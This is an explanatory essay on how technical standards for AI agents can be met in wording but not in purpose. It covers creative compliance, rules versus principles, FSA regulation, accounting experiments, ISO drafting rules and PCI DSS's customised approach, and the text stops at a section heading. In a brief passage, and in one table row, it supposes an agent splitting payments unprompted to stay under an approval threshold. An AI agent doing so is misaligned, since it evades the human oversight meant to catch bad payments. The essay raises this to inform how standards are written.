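# Letter versus spirit compliance in technical standards for AI agents

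## What it means to meet the wording of a standard and miss its purpose

Letter versus spirit compliance is the difference between meeting the wording of a requirement and achieving the result its writers wanted. Meeting the wording usually achieves that result, but sometimes people find a way to do the first without the second. Tax officials and accounting regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. It now arises with technical standards for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps using tools such as a browser, a code shell or a payment system. An agent can send money or delete files, so customers, insurers and governments want some assurance before they rely on one, and a certificate against a published standard is one way to provide it.

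In an invented example, a standard for agents states that "A human shall approve each high-risk action before the agent executes it", and it lists payments and changes to a supplier's bank details as high-risk. A vendor sells an agent that handles invoices. Before each payment, a box on a clerk's screen shows a message that the agent is ready to proceed and a large button marked "Approve". The clerk sees about two hundred of these boxes a day and clicks through them. During the audit, the vendor shows the auditor the box and a log with the clerk's name and the time beside every payment.

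A human did approve each high-risk action, and nobody lied about it. But the requirement exists so that someone who understands the action has a real chance to stop a bad one. If a forged invoice with a new account number had come up that afternoon, the clerk would have approved it with the rest.

### What a standard is and how firmly it binds

A technical standard is a published set of requirements that someone can use to assess a product or an organisation. Each requirement has a purpose, which is the result it is meant to secure. Companies meet requirements with controls, such as an approval step or a log. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, describes frameworks as guidance built on principles, often for internal use, and standards as more rigid, auditable documents that signal trustworthiness to outsiders. The report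 acknowledges that the line between the two is very blurry.

Most standards are legally voluntary, but a standard can become compulsory without changing. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. According to Trout and colleagues, no law ever directly required compliance with its standards, but building codes adopted them. In 1995, the laboratory investigated a device that cuts the current when a wire arcs. It issued a standard for the device in late 1996, and the US electrical code required the device in 1999.

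Under European law, a harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference, a product that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law, so a company can work from the wording of the standard instead of the wording of the statute.

A standard can matter to companies even if it has no legal backing. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises clients that the frameworks of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are not binding but often shape procurement and what supervisors expect of regulated companies. In cyber insurance, a lapsed or misrepresented security certificate can start a dispute over whether the insurer must pay. Because a certificate is valuable in these ways, a company that cares little about a standard's purpose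 has a reason to meet its wording as cheaply as it can.

The verb in a standard's sentence determines how binding that sentence is. Internet standards usually use the definitions in RFC 2119, which Scott Bradner wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD permits a departure for a valid reason, provided the implementer has understood and weighed the consequences. MAY marks something optional. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. An auditor working from an ISO text can record a failure only against a "shall".

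If the approval requirement had used "should", the vendor could have left out the box and still claimed conformity. Because it uses "shall", the vendor must have something that counts as approval. But "shall" doesn't define "approve", and the vendor's claim of conformity depends entirely on what that word means.

### Who does what in an assessment

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product or an organisation meets the requirements. The maker can do it alone and publish a declaration (first-party assessment), a customer can do it before buying (second-party), or an independent body can do it (third-party).

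Independent assessment divides the work among several parties:

- The standards body writes the text. ISO, for one, issues no certificates.
- The maker builds the controls and assembles the evidence. With agents this may be the company that developed the agent or the company that deploys it.
- The auditor examines the evidence and reports whether it meets the requirements.
- The certification body employs or hires the auditor, reviews the report and decides whether to issue a certificate.
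- The accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service is one example.

People further along this line know less about what really happens. The clerk knows that nobody reads the boxes. The vendor may know it too, if anyone there has looked at how fast the approvals arrive. The auditor sees a screen and a log, the certification body sees the auditor's report, the accreditation body sees a sample of the certification body's files, and the customer sees a certificate. Each of them can do their job conscientiously without learning that the boxes go unread, which the clerk could have told them.

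### Creative compliance

The socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet studied this kind of conduct in tax and accounting under the name creative compliance. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) sorts the ways people respond to a tax bill. Some pay willingly (committed compliance), some pay while complaining (capitulative compliance), and some invent expenses or carry undeclared cash abroad (non-compliance). Those with the money or know-how can instead rearrange the legal form of what they do so that they can claim an unwelcome rule does not apply, complying with the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it.

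Her examples show how little has to change for this to work. When the British government proposed to charge value added tax on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax as a business and sold the institution hot water, which carried no tax.

Financial firms were paying bonuses in shares to avoid national insurance contributions. When the government extended the charge to payments in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange", the firms switched to fine wine, which also had a clear cash value but was not traded on such an exchange.

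The "orphan subsidiary" is a closer parallel to a technical requirement because it exploited a definition. In the 1980s, British company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts. Company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. To avoid meeting either test, A would take half of B's shares and A's bank would take the other half. Each appointed half the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. A could therefore win every board vote, but B was not legally its subsidiary, so B's debts stayed out of the group's accounts.

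McBarnet identifies three kinds of raw material for such schemes. All three turn up readily in an approval requirement for agents:

- Gaps, which support the argument "where does it say I can't do that?" The requirement does not oblige the vendor to show the clerk the payee's name, so the box omits it.
- Exemptions, into which people restructure their activity. If routine actions need no approval, the vendor classes repeat payments as routine.
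- Precise definitions and thresholds. If approval starts at $10,000, a payment of $12,000 becomes two of $6,000.

She attributes creative compliance partly to loose drafting, but says it also takes active work and an attitude that treats the law as "a material to be worked on" rather than a policy to carry out. Her evidence comes from in-depth interviews with lawyers, accountants, regulators and business people, mainly in Britain and Australia. The interviews are good evidence of how the schemes work and how their designers defend them, but weaker evidence for her view that the practice is pervasive, since she did not count cases.

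The analogy between law and technical standards is weak in one place, because a vendor's reading of a standard may never come before a court. A tax scheme is only a claim to compliance until a court rules on it, and McBarnet observes that many such claims succeed because no one contests them. With a standard, the auditor is in most cases the only person in a position to contest the vendor's reading.

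A related term, compliance theatre, means visible compliance activity that has little or no effect on the risk, whatever the motive. The clicked-through box is an example, but it counts as creative compliance only if the vendor deliberately set it up that way.

### What creative compliance is not

Fraud depends on a falsehood. If the vendor had written a script to fill the log with approvals that no clerk gave, it would have fabricated evidence, and the meaning of "approve" would be irrelevant. A creative complier can disclose everything and argue that it met the standard's wording. McBarnet has called this a kind of "fraud insurance", because a court can reject a tax device without anyone calling it fraud.

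The line between complying with a rule's wording and breaking the rule is not always clear, and McBarnet reports that the Australian tax commissioner saw some schemes starting to cross it. Her *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?* (2006) discusses the American energy company whose accounts hid its true condition, and argues that business practices which might be criminal in one legal structure could be repackaged in another and claimed as lawful. In the approval case, a log entry that records a click at 10:42 is true. If the column heading is changed to "Reviewed", the entry becomes a claim that the clerk carried out a review, which a vendor who knows that clerks do not read the box should not make.

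An honest failure can look the same from outside as creative compliance. A vendor may design the approval box in good faith and test it on a few users, then find that clerks at a busy customer have stopped reading it. The difference lies in what the vendor knew and did next. When both see approvals arriving a second apart, a vendor acting in good faith redesigns the screen, while one practising creative compliance keeps the box because the auditor accepts it. This matters a good deal when deciding how to treat the vendor, but hardly at all to a customer who has lost money.

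Sometimes even sincere, skilful compliance misses a standard's purpose because the requirement itself is flawed. If an agent trades in fractions of a second, or if its actions are too technical for the approver to judge, requiring human approval won't provide protection, however well the approval screen is designed. Trout and colleagues worry that legislators could lock into law a standard that is uncorrelated with risk, or one that companies can easily game. More precise drafting can help with a requirement that people game, but one that has no bearing on the risk needs replacing, because more precise wording would only make companies follow a useless requirement more carefully.

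A company can also break the wording of a standard and serve its purpose. Suppose another vendor lets the agent issue payments without asking anyone, but the bank holds them for a day while an accountant checks the batch against the original invoices and cancels anything odd. The standard requires the human check before the agent acts, so on a strict reading this vendor fails, although its customers are probably safer than those of the vendor with the box.

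Setting wording against purpose gives four combinations, here for the same invoice agent.

| Wording | Purpose | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | The clerk sees the payee, the amount and any change of bank details, has time to check them and the authority to refuse, and approves before the payment goes out. |
| Met | Missed | The clerk clicks through two hundred uninformative boxes a day. |
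| Not met | Met | The agent issues payments unasked, and an accountant checks and can cancel them before the bank releases the money. |
| Not met | Missed | The agent pays on its own and nobody looks. |

An auditor who checks only the wording gets the top and bottom rows right, but in the rows between them wrongly passes the uninformative boxes and wrongly fails the accountant. The second mistake deserves more attention than it gets, because vendors learn from it that adopting a better control means losing the certificate.

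The table classifies outcomes, not motives. A vendor can end up in the second row through creative compliance, honest failure or a badly chosen requirement, while a fraudulent vendor misreports which row it is in. The table also simplifies, because a purpose can be partly met. Whether a clerk who catches a third of forged invoices belongs in the top row or the second depends on how much protection the standard's writers intended, which they may never have written down.

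### What governs agents in late 2026

No single standard governs agents. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a certifiable standard for how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate covers the management system, not the behaviour of a particular agent. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary guidance and offers no certification, though Trout and colleagues expect US courts to look to it more than to the ISO text. AIUC-1, from 2025, is aimed at companies that deploy agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company revises it quarterly and makes certification conditional on test results. Trout and two co-authors work for the company, a conflict of interest they disclose in their comparison of the standards.

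Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that neither the EU's AI Act nor the draft harmonised standards use "agent" as a legal category. They argue that it still covers agents, because an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. When they wrote in April, only the draft on quality management had been through public enquiry. The draft on human oversight, which would be relevant to an approval box, was still a confidential working document, and the standards bodies aimed to finish the set in the last quarter of 2026.

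The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027.

NIST also has a programme specifically for agents. Its announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (17 February 2026), sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. According to the programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST's part is to produce voluntary guidelines that inform industry's standards. It does not plan to write the certifiable text itself.

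NIST's publications on agents since then have mostly been groundwork. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, summarizes the replies to NIST's request for information on agent security. It reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established security practice needs adapting to meet them. A blog series on agent identity followed, with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

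Titles from this autumn use "SI" for "AI" because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting where more than 400 participants discussed gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to AI incidents. A week later, on 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December.

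The most practical of these documents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST wrote with NSA and CISA and published in October 2026. Its ten voluntary practices concern the training and evaluation of highly capable agents more than everyday office use. Some of the advice is qualified, such as limiting an agent's network access to a strict list of permitted sites "where possible", and an auditor could not fail anyone for not following advice worded that way.

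The same document's definition of an incident, however, extends beyond breaches of written rules. It covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies. If an agent split a large transfer to stay under an approval threshold, without being told to, it would break no written rule about amounts but could still cause an incident under this definition.

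Detailed security controls for agents are further off. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt the institute's main catalogue of security controls to AI. Its page, updated on 20 October 2026, still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases.

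## Choosing between precise rules and broad principles

Many requirements for agents have not been written yet, so their drafters can still choose between rules and principles. A rule fixes in advance what a company must do, while a principle states the required result and leaves the means to case-by-case judgement. For the invoice agent, a rule might read, "The approval screen shall show the payee, the amount and any change of bank details," and a principle might read, "The approver shall be able to make an informed decision about each high-risk action."

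The vendor whose box says only that the agent is ready to proceed fails both the rule and the principle. It could satisfy the rule next year by adding the three facts in small grey type, while under the principle it could spend the audit arguing about what "informed" means.

### When a rule pays for itself

The usual starting point is an economic argument by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which uses "standard", as lawyers do, for what is here called a principle. The difference, for Kaplow, is that lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court gives a principle much of its content afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a principle. Lawmakers work out how fast is too fast once when they set the limit, but under the ban every driver has to guess and every court has to decide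 again.

Rules take more work to write than principles, but less work to follow and apply. The one-off effort of writing a rule is worthwhile if a situation comes up often, but if it comes up rarely, it takes less work to wait and judge the few cases that arise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that drafting the approval requirement as a rule costs $1.6 million more than drafting it as a principle, because someone has to study how clerks read screens and consult vendors about layouts. The rule then saves $16,000 on every audit, since the auditor can check a list instead of watching clerks at work. After 100 audits, the savings equal the extra drafting cost.

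Suppose that vendors game the rule with screens that show the right facts in an unreadable form, and that this costs customers $6,000 more per audit than gaming the principle would. The net saving drops to $10,000 per audit, and the rule recovers its extra drafting cost only after 160 audits. In general, the break-even number of audits is the extra drafting cost divided by the net saving per audit, which is the saving minus the gaming loss. If gaming cost $16,000 or more per audit, the rule would never recover its extra drafting cost.

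Agents also change quickly, so the rule will need rewriting. If updating it costs $400,000 a year more than updating the principle, a scheme with 60 audits a year gains only $200,000 a year and takes eight years to recover the original $1.6 million. A scheme with 30 audits a year loses money annually.

The standards body pays to draft a precise rule, but vendors, auditors and customers get most of the savings from it. A body with a small budget therefore has a reason to publish a broad principle even where a rule would cost less overall.

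Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them. A small vendor without a compliance department can put three facts on a screen, but it may not know how to show that a clerk is "informed", and may not try.

Courts reduce this disadvantage over time, because each published judgment further clarifies what a principle means. Auditors' reports are usually confidential, so an auditor at one firm may work out what "informed" requires without an auditor at another firm ever hearing of it. A certification scheme that relies on principles needs to publish its interpretations if the principles are to become easier to apply.

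Kaplow also separates timing from detail, so a rule can be crude or elaborate. Requiring approval for any payment over $10,000 is a crude rule, and a vendor can escape it by splitting a payment in two. Requiring approval once payments to the same payee pass $10,000 in a week is still a rule, and it stops the simplest form of splitting. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) again treats precision and the choice between rules and principles as separate problems. If a simple rule misses its purpose, a drafter can therefore try a more detailed one before giving up on rules.

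### When principles give more certainty

Kaplow assumes that people can predict how a rule will apply more easily than how a principle will. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite thinks this is often wrong. In *Rules and Principles* (Australian Journal of Legal Philosophy, 2002), he accepts that rules give more certainty when the activity is simple and stable and involves no great economic interests, but argues that principles give more when it is complex, fast-changing and worth a lot of money.

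His reason is that certainty is a property of a body of rules as a whole. Each rule in a tax code may be clear, but well-advised taxpayers use the clear rules to work out what they can get away with. Legislators respond with exceptions and patches, which taxpayers then use in new schemes. After some years, nobody can say with confidence how the whole code treats a novel transaction. A short principle against artificial schemes might have given a more predictable answer.

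Braithwaite had seen something similar in nursing homes, which he studied with Valerie Braithwaite and other colleagues. American inspectors worked from hundreds of detailed rules, while Australian inspectors worked from 31 broad outcomes, such as whether the home felt homelike. They found that the Australian ratings were, surprisingly, more consistent. No American inspector could check every rule, so different inspectors concentrated on different ones.

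The wording cannot fully explain this, because Australian inspectors also discussed their ratings with each other and with the home's staff. Braithwaite does not consider that a flaw in the comparison, because he thinks principles work best where inspectors and the people they inspect talk regularly and develop a shared understanding of what the words require. He also thinks binding principles work better with non-binding rules attached.

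AI agents as a whole fit his description of a complex, changing and lucrative activity, but many individual requirements for agents do not. For example, how long a vendor must keep its logs is a simple question, and the answer won't change when a new model comes out.

### How principles turn back into rules

A company working under a principle has to decide for itself what the principle requires, and the auditor or regulator may disagree. The legal scholar Julia Black calls this interpretive risk. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) identifies seven paradoxes, drawing mainly on the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's main financial regulator. Several of them begin with companies trying to get rid of interpretive risk.

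Firms that want to know what a broad principle requires can ask the regulator for guidance. They want the guidance to be specific, and then treat it as a detailed rule. Regulators also develop specific interpretations of their own, so that their staff don't have to think through each case from scratch. In this way a principle can become a rule that only insiders know. For example, the rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, did not say what proportion of a company's shares had to be available to the public. The exchange nevertheless had a rule of thumb of at least 10 per cent, which regular participants knew about but a newcomer reading the rules would not.

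Publishing more guidance doesn't necessarily help. The FSA explained what it meant by treating customers fairly in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff and their lawyers searched each new speech for hints of a change. Although the principle left firms free to choose their own methods, consultants sold them systems for demonstrating compliance. Black had no detailed research on how firms used these systems, but thought it reasonable to suppose that the consultants pushed firms towards common practices.

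Principles are also difficult to enforce well. Firms stop taking a principle seriously if nobody enforces it, but they demand detailed rules to protect themselves if the regulator punishes every honest misjudgement. Principles are also weak tools against someone who doesn't want to comply. A reluctant factory owner has little room to dispute a rule that sets the size of fire doors, but can easily argue with an inspector about whether the factory has "a safe system of work".

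Black cites a 2003 review of accounting research by Mark Nelson for the point that precise rules can help a firm's compliance staff say no, at least when their colleagues can't find a way round the rules. Principles require those staff to use judgement instead, which strengthens a compliance department that already has influence and overloads one that does not. In a survey she cites, over 40 per cent of financial institutions said their systems for managing operational risk, including compliance, were significantly less developed than those for market or credit risk.

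Black's last two paradoxes concern ethics and trust. A principle should lead managers to ask whether an action is right. Because the answer is uncertain, firms hand the question to risk managers, who may instead ask how much it would cost to be caught. Working under principles can also build trust between firms and their regulator, but it requires a good deal of trust to begin with.

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan had been more pessimistic in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). British lawmakers and accounting regulators were then moving towards broader wording, partly in response to devices like the orphan subsidiary. The Companies Act 1989, for example, widened the definition of a subsidiary to include some companies over which the parent actually exercised a dominant influence. McBarnet and Whelan warned that broad wording could come to be read formally too. Companies would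 press for clear tests of what the new terms meant, obtain lawyers' opinions on borderline cases, and then work around the answers.

This could happen to the approval principle. A vendor might ask the certification body what "informed" means, and the body might reply that a screen showing the payee, the amount and any change of bank details would normally be enough. Within a year, every vendor's screen could show those three facts, and vendors could cite the reply when an auditor asks whether the clerk has time to read them.

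### The Financial Services Authority before and after 2008

The FSA's eleven Principles for Business included duties to act with due care and to treat customers fairly. The FSA never relied on principles alone. It used them alongside a handbook of several thousand pages and described its approach as "more principles-based".

Broad principles can help a regulator deal with conduct that nobody foresaw. Five Citigroup traders in London, for example, built a program that placed sell orders for government bonds on several European markets at once. The bank sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds and bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices, disrupting some markets for days. According to Black, the traders broke no specific rule, because nobody had foreseen the strategy. The FSA used two of its principles, on due care and on risk management, to fine the bank £4 million and take back £9.96 million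 of profit. People who write standards for agents face a similar problem, since they can't list in advance everything an agent might do with a payment account.

After the financial crisis, politicians and commentators blamed principles-based regulation for a "light touch" that had left banks to look after themselves. Black (2010) gives a more complicated account in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*. Detailed rules hadn't done particularly well in the crisis either, and when the FSA changed course, it kept the eleven principles and did not change the character of its rulebook.

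The Financial Services Authority (FSA) changed how it supervised banks. Before the crisis, it had checked that they had the right committees, reporting lines and risk systems, and had trusted senior managers to use them sensibly. It was supposed to monitor the mortgage lender Northern Rock on a "close and continuous" basis, but its contact with the bank was remote and occasional. After the crisis, it increased its supervisory staff by 30 per cent and looked at how banks made their money. Hector Sants, its chief executive, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA also began interviewing candidates for senior posts, and rejected 25 of them over 332 interviews.

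The FSA had been much more intrusive with firms that sold financial products to the public. There it built an entire programme on the single principle of treating customers fairly. It set six outcomes, made firms produce evidence that they were achieving them, and required undercover checks on sales staff. Some firms offered surveys showing that their customers were satisfied. The FSA refused to accept these as proof that the products were suitable, because a customer who can't judge a complicated product may be perfectly happy with a bad one. (A vendor could make the same mistake by offering a survey in which clerks say they like the approval screen.)

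Black concludes that the FSA's problem was arguably that it was "not principles based enough" with the big banks. I think that conclusion is too favourable to the retail programme.

In 2008 she had written that it was too early to know whether the programme reduced mis-selling, and the government that took office in 2010 criticised the FSA for paying too little attention to retail customers. The programme shows that a regulator can supervise intensively on the basis of one broad sentence, but it is less clear whether customers were better off.

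The FSA could also demand information all year round and impose fines. An auditor who visits a vendor once a year can usually only withhold a certificate. A certification scheme that copies the FSA's wording without similar supervision will end up closer to the way banks were regulated before 2008.

### What accountants did under each kind of wording

Accounting researchers have been able to study the two kinds of wording more directly. Their results do not all point the same way.

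Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one large American firm to describe cases in which they believed a client had tried to manage its earnings, which means choosing transactions or accounting treatments to make profits look the way managers want. The auditors described 515 attempts. Managers were more likely to structure a transaction to qualify for the treatment they wanted when the standard was precise, and more likely to leave the transaction alone and rely on a convenient judgement when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when the method matched the standard's precision in this way.

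So managers exploited both kinds of wording, in different ways. The study is limited because auditors can only recall the attempts they noticed. It also can't show how often managers would have made such attempts under the other kind of wording.

An experiment is more useful for that. Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis (2011) ran two, in which experienced preparers of financial statements decided how to classify a lease. Companies often preferred the classification that kept the lease off the balance sheet. American rules at the time had numerical tests, one of which put a lease on the balance sheet if it ran for at least 75 per cent of the asset's life. International standards set the threshold at "the major part" of that life. Under the American test, a lease for 74 per cent of the asset's life could stay off the balance sheet, whatever its substance.

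Preparers who worked with the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment. A strong audit committee (the board members who oversee the accounts) restrained preparers who used the more precise standard, but the committee's strength made little difference under the less precise one. The study linked the result partly to preparers' concern that regulators would second-guess them. Without a number to point to, they had to be ready to defend the substance of their decision.

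In two experiments, Andrew Cuccia, Karl Hackenbrack and Mark Nelson (1995) asked professional tax advisers to decide whether a client's position had enough legal support to recommend. When the threshold was a vague phrase, advisers whose clients wanted an aggressive answer interpreted the phrase generously. Replacing the phrase with a stricter numerical threshold left them about as aggressive as before, because they interpreted the evidence generously instead.

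These two sets of experiments can be reconciled by looking at what each threshold measures. Anyone can check the length of a lease, so a numerical test leaves little to argue about, though a company can redesign the lease to fit it. The strength of a legal argument is an estimate, so even with a numerical threshold, the adviser still has to judge whether the argument meets it.

Another difference is that the preparers in the lease experiments seem to have had a regulator in mind, while the tax advisers had a client who wanted a particular answer. Vague wording probably restrains people when they expect a sceptic to ask for their reasons, and leaves them freer to interpret it as they like when they don't.

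All three studies concern American professionals working on financial questions, and the experiments used hypothetical cases. The findings are still a useful warning about using numbers in agent standards. A $10,000 approval threshold resembles the lease test, because a vendor can check it exactly and also split a payment to avoid it. A requirement that the chance of a harmful action stay below one in a thousand resembles the tax threshold, because the vendor will probably estimate that chance itself.

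### Choosing the form of an agent requirement

Rules suit requirements that many vendors will meet in the same way, that an auditor can check against a fact, and that nobody gains much by avoiding. Principles suit requirements where the right method depends on the customer or will soon change, as long as someone competent will question the vendor's answer. The examples below use invented figures.

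| Requirement | Suitable form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's logs for twelve months | Rule | The answer is the same for every vendor and easy to check. |
| Withdraw an agent's credentials within 15 minutes of a stop order | Rule | A timed test settles it. |
| Give the agent no more access than its task needs | Principle | Tasks differ, and new tools keep appearing. |
| Get approval for payments over $10,000 | Rule backed by a principle | A vendor, or the agent itself, can split payments. |
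| Enable the approver to make an informed decision | Principle with example rules | Good screens differ, but small vendors need somewhere to start. |

The last two rows call for different ways of pairing a rule with a principle. For payments, both should be binding, so the vendor must meet the $10,000 rule and also ensure that nobody arranges payments to avoid approval. Black recommends this sort of combination, with detailed rules supporting principles in some areas and principles covering the gaps that people would otherwise exploit.

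A broad clause of this kind can be hard to use. Tax law has long had general provisions against abuse. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* describes them as notoriously difficult to apply, particularly in common law countries with a history of detailed tax legislation, though arguably essential to public trust in the system. Auditors who have spent years working through checklists may likewise be reluctant to fail a vendor on one general sentence at the end. The standard should therefore say plainly that meeting the rule does not excuse a breach of the principle, though this still leaves open how an auditor should decide that a breach has occurred.

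Braithwaite's arrangement of a binding principle with non-binding rules works better for the approval screen. In ISO's vocabulary, the informed decision would be a requirement ("shall") and showing the three facts on the screen would be a recommendation ("should"). A vendor that protects customers in another way, such as having an accountant check payments while the bank holds them, could then argue for its method instead of failing automatically. The payment card industry's security standard already offers companies a similar customised approach.

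The drafter also has to decide how much protection firms get from following the example rules. The FSA said that firms could use FSA-confirmed industry guidance as a "shield" against enforcement, but that it would not use the guidance as a "sword" against firms that did something else. This leaves room for a firm with a better idea, but it also protects a vendor who copies the example screen and ignores the fact that a clerk clicks through it two hundred times a day. An agent standard would be safer if it treated use of the example screen as evidence of an informed decision, which an auditor could reject after seeing how people use the screen.

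The right choice between rules and principles may change as a scheme grows. In its first year, a scheme may carry out only a few dozen audits of agents that work in quite different ways, which favours principles on Kaplow's reasoning. Once auditors have seen the same approval problem a hundred times, the scheme can turn what they have learned into rules and keep the principle in force above them.

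## Writing the purpose into a requirement

When a scheme places a principle above its rules, the principle's position in the text determines whether an auditor can enforce it. An auditor can't fail a vendor for missing a purpose that appears only in the foreword. Writing the purpose into the requirement lets the auditor do so, but someone then has to determine whether the vendor achieved it.

### Performance and proof in the ISO/IEC drafting rules

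ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), share drafting rules called the Directives, Part 2. The rules tell committees to express requirements, whenever possible, "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics" (ISO/IEC, 2021). In their example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while a performance requirement sets tests of stability and strength and lets the maker choose the legs. A table with four wooden legs that buckle would meet the design requirement but fail the performance tests.

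The rulebook also limits committees to requirements that someone can verify objectively. It bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. A committee may specify a product's reliability or lifetime only if a known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace that test.

These two rules work well together for tables, because a laboratory can load a table until it breaks. They conflict when the purpose is hard to measure. The approval step for an invoice agent is meant to have the clerk stop bad payments, but a forged invoice may turn up only twice a year, and the auditor can't wait for one. "The approver shall be able to make an informed decision" has much the same defect as "sufficiently strong", so an ISO committee would have to attach a test to it before making it a requirement. A committee that can't think of a test will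 fall back on something an auditor can see, such as a box and a log, so conscientiously following the verifiability rule can lead to a box that the clerk just clicks through.

ISO/IEC warn that performance requirements can lead to complicated, costly and lengthy testing, and that drafters can accidentally leave out an important feature. When a committee can't work out the necessary performance, it may name a material or product instead, but should add "or any other material or product proved to be equally suitable". A similar phrase in the approval requirement would help the vendor whose accountant checks payments while the bank holds them, but it would not settle who has to prove that the accountant is equally suitable, or how.

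For complex products, the rulebook also allows a standard to require that suppliers publish performance data instead of reaching a set level. An agent vendor might have to state what share of forged invoices its customers' clerks catch, but it could then publish a figure of 30 per cent and keep its certificate. ISO/IEC do not accept this approach for health and safety requirements, and a scheme for agents that move money has good reason to be equally strict.

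The rulebook allows committees to explain why they included a characteristic but doesn't require them to. Newer ISO/IEC guidance (2026) on drafting for conformity assessment makes it a principle to separate types of provision, such as requirements, test methods and the rules of a certification scheme. For agents, this separation would let a standard state a stable outcome while the scheme changes the test as vendors learn what the test contains.

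### How PCI DSS lets a firm meet an objective its own way

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) is the fullest working model of a requirement with a purpose attached. It applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data. Since version 4.0, published in March 2022, firms can choose between two approaches. Under the defined approach, a firm does what the requirement says and the assessor (auditor) follows the tests printed in the standard. Under the customised approach, the firm designs its own control, which must meet an objective printed beneath the requirement.

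Requirement 1.2.2 closely resembles the approval requirement for agents. It requires a firm to have changes to network connections and to security controls such as firewalls "approved and managed in accordance with the change control process". The objective gives the purpose of this approval, which is that changes "cannot result in misconfiguration, implementation of insecure services, or unauthorized network connections".

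Suppose that a firm wants to replace the human approver with software that tries out each firewall change on a copy of the network and blocks the unsafe ones. It would go through these steps:

1. The firm fills in a controls matrix, which describes the software, explains how it meets the objective and sets out how the firm will keep it working.
2. It carries out a targeted risk analysis. As Goodspeed (2022), in *PCI DSS v4.0*, reports, this must show that the control protects card data at least as well as the defined requirement would.
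3. It tests the software, for example by feeding it unsafe changes, and records what it tested, when, by what method and with what results. It also keeps evidence that the software goes on working.
4. The assessor reads all this and then devises new tests, because the printed ones were written for a different control. According to Cumberland and Holloway, in *The New Approach To Reporting*, those tests must establish both that the control meets the objective and that the firm maintains it. The assessor runs them and reports the results.

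Because of the risk analysis in step 2, the defined requirement still matters to a firm that has departed from it. No control could guarantee an objective as absolute as "cannot result in misconfiguration", and a lenient assessor might settle for much less. Comparing the software with an ordinary approval process gives the assessor a more realistic minimum.

Under the standard, the firm and the assessor should also make sure they agree that the control fully meets the objective. This avoids surprises, but it may make it harder for an assessor to reject the control after months of discussion. An assessor who helped to design or implement the control is not allowed to assess it.

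Firms that assess themselves by questionnaire can't use the customised approach, although they can hire an assessor for a full report instead. Several requirements have no stated objective, so firms must meet them as written or qualify for an exception. One of these requires certain firms to detect and deal promptly with failures of critical security controls. The card brands and the banks that process merchants' payments may add their own restrictions.

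The PCI Security Standards Council intends the approach for "risk-mature" organisations, which have, among other things, an established risk programme and staff who can carry out complex risk analyses. It doubts that the approach suits a firm that needs an assessor's help to design its control, since the firm may struggle to maintain the control afterwards. It also says that the approach is not a workaround for a firm that discovers halfway through an assessment that it has missed a requirement. Switching then would probably delay the assessment significantly.

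The PCI Security Standards Council gives no cost estimate for a customised control, but says that one takes more effort to document and validate than a defined control. Its later guidance, announced in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, adds that incomplete documents may leave an assessor unable to validate a control. A large bank can absorb the extra work, but a vendor with ten employees may decide that the defined control is cheaper, even if its own approval process is unusually good.

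### Whether an assessor can use the objective against a firm

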